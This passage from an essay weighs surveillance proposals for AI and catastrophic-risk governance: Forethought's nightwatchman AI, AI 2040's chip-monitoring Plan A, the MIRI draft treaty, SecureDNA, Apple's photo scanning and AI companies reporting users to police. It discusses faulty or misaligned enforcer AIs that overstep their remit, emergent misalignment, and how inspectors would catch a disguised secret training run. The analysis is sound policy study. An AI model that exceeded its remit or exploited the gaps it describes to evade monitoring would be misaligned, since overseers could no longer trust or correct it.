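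The nightwatchmen would need to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. If there were 100 billion nightwatchmen, keeping the expected total to 0.01 failures would require each to have a lifetime failure probability of no more than one in 10 trillion.

### How closely the nightwatchmen would watch

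Forethought concedes that surveillance "would probably have to be fairly extensive". The nightwatchman would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or interfere with its monitoring, which might mean watching every large industrial facility in the star system. Forethought notes the resemblance to Bostrom's freedom tags but hopes that the AI will not have to watch every individual. Whether this hope is realistic depends on unknown physics, such as the size of the smallest machine that could trigger vacuum decay.

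The ban on astronomical suffering may require much more surveillance. Forethought describes a related difficulty in a trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run computers that generate pleasure, which Andy values, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. Earl cannot tell from Earth what Andy's computers are running. A night-watchman AI looking for tortured minds would likewise have to examine the computations themselves. The AI 2040 supplement says advanced AIs might have to think hard even to settle the exact bounds of torture and slavery.

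If many of the colonists are minds running on computers, auditing those computers could amount to reading their thoughts, as the God Machine does. A promise to watch only large industrial facilities would not protect their privacy, because they would be running inside one.

Forethought suggests matching the intensity of monitoring to the harm. If lax surveillance let a few people avoid taxes, that would not be a disaster, but the checks against vacuum decay would have to be extremely robust. This sensible approach would work well if the two offences left evidence in different places. Tax evasion shows up in accounts, and vacuum decay would presumably require very unusual apparatus, so the AI could examine the apparatus closely and barely look at the accounts. The approach would fail if someone could build the apparatus at home out of ordinary parts, because the AI would then have to search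 every home and would see plenty of evidence of tax evasion along the way. Even if it ignored that evidence, people would have lost their privacy.

The surveillance could also end. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies apart, and eventually nothing that happens in one will affect the others. The nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off, because a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after this point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance.

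These nightwatchmen might run for many billions of years, compared with 200 for Goertzel's AI Nanny. Even a small fraction of all future people could be an enormous number, and someone born in the middle of the period would have no chance of seeing it end. Forethought acknowledges that switching the nightwatchmen off would also leave later civilisations free to create suffering.

### A flaw in every copy

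If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could affect every settled star system at once, and no one would be strong enough to correct it. Forethought suggests partly reducing this risk by building them to different designs that enforce the same rules. But each additional design adds another chance for a mistake, and one faulty nightwatchman might be enough to let somebody destroy everything.

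Suppose, for illustration, that each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw and that the flaws are unrelated. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every star system has a faulty nightwatchman. With ten designs, each used in a tenth of the systems, the chance that at least one is faulty rises to about 9.6%, but each flaw affects only a tenth of the systems. Using several designs therefore helps contain a flaw that makes the nightwatchman a local tyrant, but it makes things worse if the flaw lets somebody trigger vacuum decay, because a single faulty design is enough to allow that.

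Each system could instead have two nightwatchmen of different designs. If either could stop a forbidden act alone, the act would succeed only if both were faulty, a 0.01% chance. But either could also abuse its power alone, so the chance of having a faulty enforcer able to do so would be about 2%. If both had to agree before acting, the chance of missing a forbidden act would be about 2% and the chance that faulty enforcers could abuse their power would be 0.01%. Neyman suggests a similar system of checks and balances, in which one AI chooses an action, another checks that it is within the remit, and a third carries it out. Compared with letting either nightwatchman act alone, this protects people better against an overbearing enforcer but less well against a missed attack.

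### Whether anyone can guarantee the remit

Forethought would not trust any current government with such surveillance, because technology that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits, and cites structured transparency as a sketch of how this might work. Without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought "would probably oppose" its own proposal.

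Mathematicians can already prove that certain small programs meet their specifications. Such a proof does not show that the specification is right, and nobody has a mathematical definition of aggression or suffering. Testing cannot replace proof at the reliability Forethought wants. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate was below one in 10 trillion, they would need about 30 trillion tests, each as realistic as the situations the night-watchman would face.

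Current AI systems fall far short of this standard. The commenter on Neyman's post who doubted that simple rules could describe international politics also thinks that every attempt to build an AI out of clear-cut rules has failed. The systems that do work consist of billions of numerical weights, and their makers can get the behaviour they want only with some probability. This does not show that a reliable remit is impossible, because engineers might build a nightwatchman quite differently, and tests before release could catch the most common failures. But an AI that kept to its remit only most of the time would be far too dangerous to put in charge of a star system.

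Another commenter raises a related problem, citing emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. The commenter infers that an AI trained to carry out a night watchman's short list of duties would probably acquire many other values too, so governments could not rely on it to be politically neutral.

The treaty could restrict what the AI can physically observe, so that privacy depends less on the AI's values. An AI that receives only satellite pictures and laboratory inspection reports cannot read anybody's letters, whatever its values. This would protect privacy as long as the AI could not get more information, but an AI that can destroy an army's weapons could probably also build its own microphones.

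## AI 2040's Plan A, which monitors chips instead of people

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, is a treaty between states, not a dominant AI. It is relevant here because it tries to prevent one grave harm, the creation of superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe, by controlling the specialised chips needed to build it. Governments would monitor those chips instead of everyone who might build such an AI. In the *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

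### Finding the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) gives the main reasons for starting with computing power: the most advanced AI requires it, inspectors can measure it, and only a few companies supply the hardware.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of Plan A's text, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The United States and China don't trust each other, so the deal has to hold even if each side cheats as much as it can. A handful of factories make the chips that companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design. The two governments would order these factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to check. To find chips already in use, they would look for giant data centres, which consume whole power stations' worth of electricity, and trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. They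 would then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each government could audit the other's work. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt the other's work at any time.

The planners estimate that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that China would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to develop a dangerous AI. They put a secret project's chance of success below 10% and conclude that it would not be worth attempting, in a passage quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement. A reader objects that China might still benefit from signing the treaty and cheating, because the treaty would slow America down.

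People would run this system until about 2040. If by then they were very confident that AIs shared their aims, they would give AIs the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear missiles, and Plan A would start to resemble Neyman's night watchman.

### What the inspectors would learn

Inspectors would know where the chips were, who owned them and how well the owners guarded them, but nobody would have to register a phone or laptop. Operators of data centres that trained AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Companies would have to publish their research, though not the numerical weights of their models.

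Inspectors also have to distinguish training a new AI from running an existing one, so they need to know something about what the chips are doing. One method uses devices attached to the network cables to copy the data going in and out. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of jobs with the declared program and check that the results match the copied output. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of such a system that the company is building on a rack of Nvidia chips.

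Inspectors would need to check only a small fraction of computing jobs. Suppose a company had to disguise a secret training run as a million ordinary jobs, and inspectors reran one job in every 100,000. They would expect to pick ten of the fake jobs, and the chance of missing them all would be about 0.005%. The chance of rerunning any particular person's conversation with a chatbot would be only one in 100,000. Sampling works because a training run is so large. If a single person asked an AI for help with a virus, the inspectors would almost certainly miss it. To catch every such request, somebody would have to check every conversation.

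Even the sampled jobs could stay private. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form, and inspectors receive only the information both sides have agreed to disclose. The design still needs guards and physical inspections to ensure that nobody has wired the devices incorrectly. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that would let one country prove to the other that it had run the right program on its private data without revealing the data.

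These methods are good at keeping American secrets from Chinese inspectors. They would be less useful to an American who wanted to keep secrets from the American government, which could pressure the company that runs the data centre and change the rules on what it must disclose.

### The dispute over a "global panopticon"

Several critics said that Plan A would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in July 2026 with *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which compares the chip rules to American regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register with the government and accept inspections. This annoys doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and people who don't make or use such drugs hardly notice. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from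 about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden.

The comparison is good, but it understates his case in one respect, because pharmacies record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors can search, whereas very few private individuals buy AI chips. His example, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000.

Alexander also argues that people already accept worse monitoring than Plan A's. Banks, for example, know whom their customers pay. He says that the Trump administration introduced several strict controls on chip sales in January 2026, including identity checks on buyers, and that Plan A's critics didn't object. He also cites a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier because of posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided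 not to. Alexander says Plan A would improve matters by requiring "zero data retention" in consumer AI, meaning companies would not store people's conversations.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* presents the data that passes through the chips as a bigger worry than the chips themselves. It argues that the taps on the cables would give governments physical access to readable copies of what people ask AIs and what the AIs answer. The planners expect almost the whole economy to depend on AI, so the copies would include business plans, engineering designs and political campaign strategies.

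The critic also finds the promise of zero data retention weak. Plan A would cap computing power at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips with a full guarantee, 100 million with a partial, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with no guarantee. If companies used all of these allowances, only about a millionth of the computing power would come with the full guarantee. The plan has no mechanism to stop either government from dropping the guarantee. It would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines, so anyone who wanted an advanced AI would have to use a monitored data centre.

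Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the planners, answered that the alternatives would create even worse opportunities for surveillance, except for Plan S, a much longer halt to AI development. Under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have the best AI, and the public would know more about how they trained it. He added that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much wider use of zero data retention.

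Another commenter pointed out that the American government could already, in theory, read conversations with any AI that runs on a large company's servers. Companies in different countries might compete for customers by offering privacy, and European governments might audit one another to protect their own secrets. The critic replied that open-weight models let a medium-sized company run AI on its own servers. These models may even protect people who never use them, as strong encryption does, because if enough people use encryption, the government cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt. A different commenter said that the government now needs a good reason to compel a company to hand over records, and that direct access to the hardware would be a major escalation.

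Alexander is right about the register of chips, which would give governments very little information about most people. He is less convincing when he treats the whole plan as ordinary industrial regulation, because equipment that lets inspectors check a sample of conversations could also let a government read all of them. But if Plan A could work with much more zero data retention, as Kokotajlo concedes, delaying superintelligence does not require storing everyone's conversations.

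The pressure to store them comes partly from a different harm, engineered pandemics. One commenter expected terrorists to create them if the planners dropped the ban on open-weight models. Kokotajlo agreed that this would probably happen eventually, though he thought better defences might prevent the worst outcomes. Counting chips can reveal a huge training run but not what one person asks an existing model.

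A commenter in the same discussion doubts that the privacy protections would survive negotiation, because for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar plan that leaves more of it with the governments carrying it out. They ask why China would agree to Plan A with zero data retention when it could have Plan A without that protection. Kokotajlo answers that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be much less dangerous than a single dictator. That may be true, but it gives people no specific protection against their own government.

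### When ordinary computers are enough

Alexander accepts that Plan A can't work indefinitely. If universities could train a dangerous AI on the computers they already have, anyone could hide enough hardware, and neither government could be sure that the other was complying. The planners therefore want to use the treaty to make AI safe within a decade or two, before monitoring chips stops working.

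Phones and laptops are poor substitutes for AI chips today. According to Alexander, the largest successful training run spread across many locations was only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. The planners estimate that a secret project would need to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, the planners would limit it or have manufacturers redesign the devices so that they could not train AI. A redesign would work like the fence along the cliff, but it would not affect devices people had already bought.

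Better algorithms are a more serious threat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third every year. The draft treaty in the paper would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored data centres. The table shows what would happen to that limit if the trend continued. It assumes that a dangerous AI would now take 10^26 operations to train, though nobody knows the real number, and that each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second.

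| Years of progress | Operations needed | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | About 400 years |
| 3 | About 4 × 10^24 | About 15 years |
| 5 | About 4 × 10^23 | About 20 months |
| 7 | About 5 × 10^22 | About two months |
| 10 | About 2 × 10^21 | About two and a half days |

The limit of 16 chips would be very safe at first but nearly useless within seven years. Governments could keep lowering it, but they would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and his co-authors doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that regulating mobile devices in detail faces severe political obstacles in sensitive areas such as weapons.

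The trend might not continue under a treaty. A commenter on Plan A claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. If so, restricting chips would slow that progress too. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A similar jump might leave governments no time to lower their limits.

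### Watching researchers instead

If dangerous AI could run on ordinary hardware, controlling the chips would no longer help, and governments would have to control the knowledge of how to build it. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic wants governments to control that knowledge now. The critic compares AI research to work on radar and nuclear weapons, which the American government has kept secret for decades. The critic thinks researchers should need a security clearance and face severe penalties for passing on what they know. The United States and China would each keep officials constantly present in the other's laboratories. Ideally, the critic would make it illegal to fund AI research or train new researchers.

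Plan A does almost the opposite. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo lists "total research transparency" as its second principle, after buying time. If companies had to publish their discoveries, they would gain less by racing, and regulators could ban the dangerous discoveries. The planners replied to the critic that restricting speech is generally bad and would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. But they were open to a stricter version if governments were willing and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

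The critic answered that removing the profit from secrecy won't stop the discoveries, because companies have often given theirs away, as Google did with the transformer. One planner apparently accepts part of this. According to a commenter, he said on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mostly on regulation, rather than on transparency alone.

Another commenter asked what would happen if researchers found an extremely efficient algorithm while officials from both countries were in each other's laboratories. Despite the secrecy, both governments would know the algorithm, and either could run it covertly. The critic conceded that this would be very bad news and defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time. Policing researchers would therefore intrude on thousands of people without restoring the assurance that counting chips gives.

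Another commenter would rather have governments dismantle advanced chip factories and the specialised machines inside them than police ideas. Rebuilding everything might take 10 to 20 years. The commenter believes that most existing chips wear out after about five years, including any that people had hidden. The planners thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a greater advantage in a world with few other chips. The idea is attractive for privacy because officials would inspect factories instead of researchers. But the economic cost would be huge, and it would not help if somebody found an AI algorithm that ran on old laptops.

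### Which rules in the 2025 draft reach individuals

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their draft treaty in November 2025. It would control chips and restrict research until superintelligence could be made safe, which might take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

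Under the table's assumptions, 16 unmonitored H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10^24. The chip restriction would therefore make it hard to break the absolute ban in secret but would do little to stop someone from exceeding the lower threshold without approval.

The draft relies on national intelligence agencies as well as technical inspection. The agencies would help police find existing chips, as would sales records, whistleblowers, measurements of electricity use and short-notice inspections.

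| Rule | What officials would examine | Whom it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the size of training runs | The work done in monitored data centres | Mainly companies and their staff |
| No more than 16 H100s outside those centres | Sales records, electricity use and premises | Owners of about $500,000 worth of chips |
| Search for existing chips | Intelligence reports and whistleblowers' accounts | People suspected of hiding chips, and possibly their contacts |
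| Ban on research leading towards superintelligence | Interviews, intelligence reports and approved training runs | Researchers with the relevant skills |

The ban on research reaches furthest into people's lives. Scher and his co-authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, which would keep the monitored group small. They want officials to use non-invasive methods, such as interviewing researchers, and to check that approved training runs use only known techniques.

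It is much easier to show that a data centre is not training a forbidden AI than that a researcher is not thinking about one. A training run needs electricity and thousands of chips, but somebody can work out a new algorithm with a notebook. If an interview reveals nothing, the researcher may be innocent or may have lied convincingly. Officials who wanted more certainty would need to read researchers' messages or listen to their conversations, and Scher and his co-authors don't explain how governments would resist that temptation.

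AI 2040 admits that authoritarian governments could misuse the tracking of researchers and the centralisation of AI, and suggests multilateral oversight, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. It argues that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That comparison may justify the treaty, but the researchers would still be under surveillance, and the pressure to watch them more closely would grow as algorithms improved.

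### Scarce, detectable and hard to replace

A chokepoint can replace surveillance of people only while the harm requires something scarce, detectable and hard to substitute. If the item is common, as the glass and metal are in Bostrom's thought experiment, guarding it means watching everybody. If inspectors can't detect it from outside, they have to search homes or question people. If a plotter can use something else instead, guarding the item won't prevent the harm. AI chips largely meet all three conditions today, but they could fail the third if better algorithms let ordinary computers do the same job.

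Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare tracking AI chips with controls on fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a nuclear bomb. Fissile material is a more durable chokepoint than chips because it is radioactive, requires large specialised plants to produce, and can't be replaced by any ordinary material. Better bomb designs can use somewhat less of it, but physics prevents the amount needed from falling to a third every year.

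Even so, the material has become easier to make in secret, because modern centrifuges need much less space and electricity than early enrichment plants did. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it to inspectors. Nuclear controls therefore also depend on intelligence agencies and informants, who watch some people closely.

Biology fits the conditions less well. An attacker can grow a few virus particles into as many as they want, so inspectors cannot rely on weighing stocks as they do with plutonium. Much of the equipment is also common in hospitals and universities. But one of Astral Codex Ten's commenters points out that even with an AI's advice, an amateur would still have to buy the equipment and reagents, set everything up and understand what had gone wrong when it failed. Some of those purchases, especially synthetic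 DNA, are unusual enough to check.

Plan A would also keep the most advanced tools in a few places, because AI that helps scientists cure cancer could also help someone make a biological weapon. It would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all the parties would monitor heavily. People working in the zones would give up much of their privacy, while people outside would keep theirs. But this monitoring would miss an attacker who could grow a virus with older equipment outside the zones.

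## Screening that reveals only violations

A company can check an order for synthetic DNA and learn only whether it contains something dangerous, without learning what the customer is working on. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without anyone seeing what is inside. Bostrom and Forethought both hope that structured transparency could limit a powerful surveillance system to its proper task.

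### Who may learn what

A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who may know what, when they may know it and how they may use it. The secret ballot is an old example, since it lets everyone learn the totals without revealing how anyone else voted.

Trask and colleagues explain why such rules are usually hard to enforce. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Information also comes in bundles, so a woman who shows a barman her driving licence to prove her age also shows him her name and address. An overseer could handle the licence for her, but then somebody would have to supervise that overseer.

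Cryptography can help because it lets computers calculate an answer from data that nobody involved can read. An age check in a bar would need five properties to be fully trustworthy:

- **Input privacy:** the bar never sees the customer's date of birth.
- **Output privacy:** the bar can't work out the date from the answers, as it could by asking whether she was over 18, over 19, over 20 and so on.
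- **Input verification:** the date really came from the licensing office.
- **Output verification:** the program really compared that date with today's.
- **Flow governance:** the bar can't change the question on its own, for instance to ask where she lives.

The first four properties ensure that the system answers the agreed question correctly and reveals nothing else, but not that the question is a good one. Trask and his co-authors accept that somebody could use the same tools to manipulate people, and say that one must always ask whom an arrangement is ideal for.

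### Three bank robberies and 150,000 phones

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding the entries that several lists have in common without revealing the other entries. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, applied it to a real police investigation. In 2009 and 2010, robbers known as the High Country Bandits held up a series of banks in Arizona and Colorado. The FBI obtained records of the phones that had been near three of the banks at the time of the robberies, about 150,000 in all. Only one phone had been near all three, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. (Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* says that two numbers matched.)

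The search worked, but the FBI also received the numbers of about 149,999 innocent people. No public procedure showed whether it kept those numbers, investigated them or passed them on.

Under the proposed method, investigators would receive the phone companies' records in encrypted form, and several agencies would each hold one of the keys. Quartz describes a version in which the keys belong to the FBI, the court that authorised the search and a body answerable to the legislature. The encryption is randomised at first, so the same phone number looks different each time it appears and nobody can compare the lists. Each agency in turn replaces its layer of encryption with a temporary one that always turns the same number into the same code. The agencies can then see which codes appear on every list, but they still can't read any of the numbers. They decrypt only the shared codes.

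The temporary layers have to give the same result whatever order the agencies apply them in. For example, suppose the phone number is 5, and each agency raises the number it receives to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. If the first agency's power is 3 and the second's is 7, the number becomes 10 and then 14. If the second agency goes first, it becomes 17 and then 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work backwards without the keys.

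If far more codes match than the agencies expected, any one of them can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read the results. The first version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 records. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) cut this to 10.5 minutes, so speed is no reason for the police to keep collecting the numbers in readable form.

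A match can still point to an innocent person. Suppose a region has 5 million phones and a separate random set of 50,000 was near each of three bank robberies. About five phones would have been near all three by chance. A fourth robbery would reduce the expected number to 0.05. But people don't move at random, and a delivery driver might well pass four banks on the same road.

### DNA orders that the screening service cannot read

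SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, has to keep customers' designs and its list of the most dangerous sequences secret. The designs may be valuable, and a readable list would help anyone who wanted to make a weapon. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain how the system protects both in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

Software at the DNA manufacturer cuts each order into overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long, and translates the DNA into the proteins it could produce. It then disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to a group of key servers, which scramble it with a secret key and send it back. The software removes the disguise, leaving a code that depends on the piece and the key, although the servers never received the undisguised piece. The software sends the codes to a database that holds the list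 of hazards, scrambled with the same key. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

Without a secret key, somebody could encode every likely sequence and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore divides the key among several servers so that, for instance, any three out of five can do the scrambling together. Each server's share is like a point on a line, and the key is like the place where that line crosses the edge of a graph. One point reveals nothing about the key, but two determine it. A more complicated curve can require three points, or 30. The servers also change their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the next change.

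The manufacturer still knows what it is making, so the design is hidden mainly from the screening service. This secrecy is more valuable for benchtop machines, which laboratories often buy to avoid showing their designs to another company. The screening result is final on these machines, whereas a manufacturer can treat it as advice.

The system screened more than 150,000 real genes and shorter pieces of DNA, 67 million letters in all, from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. It flagged 0.91% of the genes and denied 0.41%. Baum and colleagues found no random false alarms, because every denied gene came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one. They estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would be denied at first, and that $50,000 worth of hardware could screen all the world's orders for the next five years.

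These figures measure how well the system recognises dangerous DNA, not dangerous people. At a denial rate of 0.41%, it would have denied roughly 600 of the sequences, though presumably all or nearly all of the customers were legitimate researchers. SecureDNA therefore includes certificates that let authorised laboratories order hazardous DNA. Whoever issues them has to know who the researchers are and what they work on.

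Many suppliers already screen their orders, but the law mostly leaves it to them. Baum and his co-authors estimate that members of an industry consortium voluntarily monitor about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of one such supplier, asks Congress for binding rules because companies that skip screening can win the orders that careful ones refuse. A new American policy covers federally funded science, but according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Congress still has to close the gap for other buyers. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a January 2026 bill that would do so by making gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers.

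The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced a similar system for finding images of child sexual abuse. Its *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* describes how an iPhone would turn each picture into a code before uploading it to iCloud. Cropping a picture slightly or making it black and white would not change the code. The phone would then compare the code with an unreadable list of codes for known abuse images, without revealing the result to the owner or to Apple.

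Apple's system for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would reveal an account's matches to Apple only when there were 30 of them, according to iMore's *Apple shares a security threat review for its new CSAM detection feature*. Each match would in effect give Apple one point on a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Once an account reached the threshold, an employee would look at the matching pictures. The cryptographer Mihir Bellare assessed the design in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, and concluded that pictures outside the list would stay invisible to the system.

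Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion. According to *Apple to tune CSAM system to keep one-in-a-trillion false positive deactivation threshold*, it found three false matches in a test on 100 million innocent pictures, but based the threshold on a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, somebody with a million photos should expect one false match. If the errors were unrelated, the chance of the 30 false matches needed to flag that account would be around one in 10^33, so the one-in-a-trillion figure looks very cautious.

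But one error can make others more likely. If one photo of a family at the beach matched wrongly, 29 others taken a few seconds later might match too. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers also produced pairs of completely different images with the same code, so someone might be able to send a victim harmless-looking pictures that matched the list. The employee's review guarded against both problems, but the employee would be looking at an innocent person's private photos.

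Most critics worried more about the list than about the arithmetic. Civil liberties groups feared that governments would force Apple to add other material, such as photographs of a protest. Apple replied that it would use only codes supplied by at least two child safety organisations under different governments, as Educated Guesswork describes. This would stop one government from adding a picture by itself, but two governments with similar enemies could cooperate to add one. Phone owners could not check the list, because the encryption that hid the abuse images would also hide anything else on it.

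Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. When it later explained the decision, it largely accepted its critics' argument that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

People accepted SecureDNA far more readily than Apple's system. The two use closely related mathematics, so the cryptography does not explain the difference. A customer who orders DNA is asking a company to make something, and expects the company to care what it is. Apple's system would have searched iPhone owners' own photographs, and the search might have led to a criminal investigation. SecureDNA can also do its job just by refusing an order, whereas Apple's system was useful mainly if it led investigators to a person.

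### The European scanning law

The European Union has been arguing about the same question since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a permanent law against child sexual abuse online. The proposal, which critics call "Chat Control", would have let authorities order messaging services to scan users' messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position, but opponents quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said the new text would still put companies under pressure to scan "voluntarily".

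A temporary law that let companies scan messages voluntarily expired in April 2026. In July the European Parliament let it return. More members voted to reject it than to keep it, but IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension* reports that rejection needed an absolute majority of 361 votes. The restored law lasts until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. It also rules out scanning messages on a phone before encryption, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, and requires a person to confirm any suspected case before a company reports it.

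In late November 2026 the permanent law was still being negotiated. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. They had not agreed whether companies could look for new abuse images and for adults grooming children, or only for known images. They also disagreed about whether scanning should be limited to particular suspects and require a judge's approval. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

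### When AI companies call the police

AI companies' searches for planned violence are much less restricted. People can describe a murder in endless ways, so the companies can't just match text against a list of forbidden sentences, and their software has to judge what a conversation means. At OpenAI, automated systems flag worrying conversations for employees to review. The employees may contact the police if they find what the company called "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*.

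OpenAI applied this standard when it decided not to report the Canadian user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Families of the victims have since filed seven lawsuits, and OpenAI says it would report the same account today.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how hard it is to decide when to call the police. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's staff discussed about ten cases to settle that question. The company had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone. Judging from the chats alone, he may have looked at least as dangerous as the Tumbler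 Ridge killer. A lower threshold for reporting would therefore have caught the killer but also sent police to the homes of people who were only fantasising.

OpenAI has lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police, or at least reports many more of them. It used to make about 15 to 30 referrals a year. The company now says it made more than 200 in three months, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). If both figures count the same thing, the annual rate has risen roughly 27 to 53 times. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 200 referrals involved dangerous people, or how many other conversations employees read and decided not to report. Constantin reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) that OpenAI has promised a safety report in 2027.

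Some reports may have prevented a murder. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a car park. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He had claimed to own several guns, but his lawyer later said he had none. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but few people would have wanted OpenAI to wait to find out.

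Anthropic has also reported users of its chatbot, Claude. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two such reports within six weeks and objects that the company has published no threshold for either.

Parents may be told, as well as the police. Since July 2026, ChatGPT has notified parents whose account is linked to a teenager's if OpenAI bans the teenager over violent threats, according to 24.hu's *Kulcsfontosságú funkciókkal bővült a ChatGPT szülői felügyelet módja* (2026).

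An AI can also respond without disclosing anything. OpenAI says that when recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will give less information that could be misused. If the danger is that somebody will learn how to make a virus, refusing to explain may be enough. Refusing does much less to protect a woman whose former boyfriend wants to hurt her and already knows where she parks.

### Whether a machine that tells nobody can invade privacy

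Suppose a dominant AI reads everyone's diaries, finds no plans for mass murder, deletes what it has read and tells nobody. The diarists have lost privacy on the control account, but on the access account they have lost it only if an AI counts as somebody who can read a diary.

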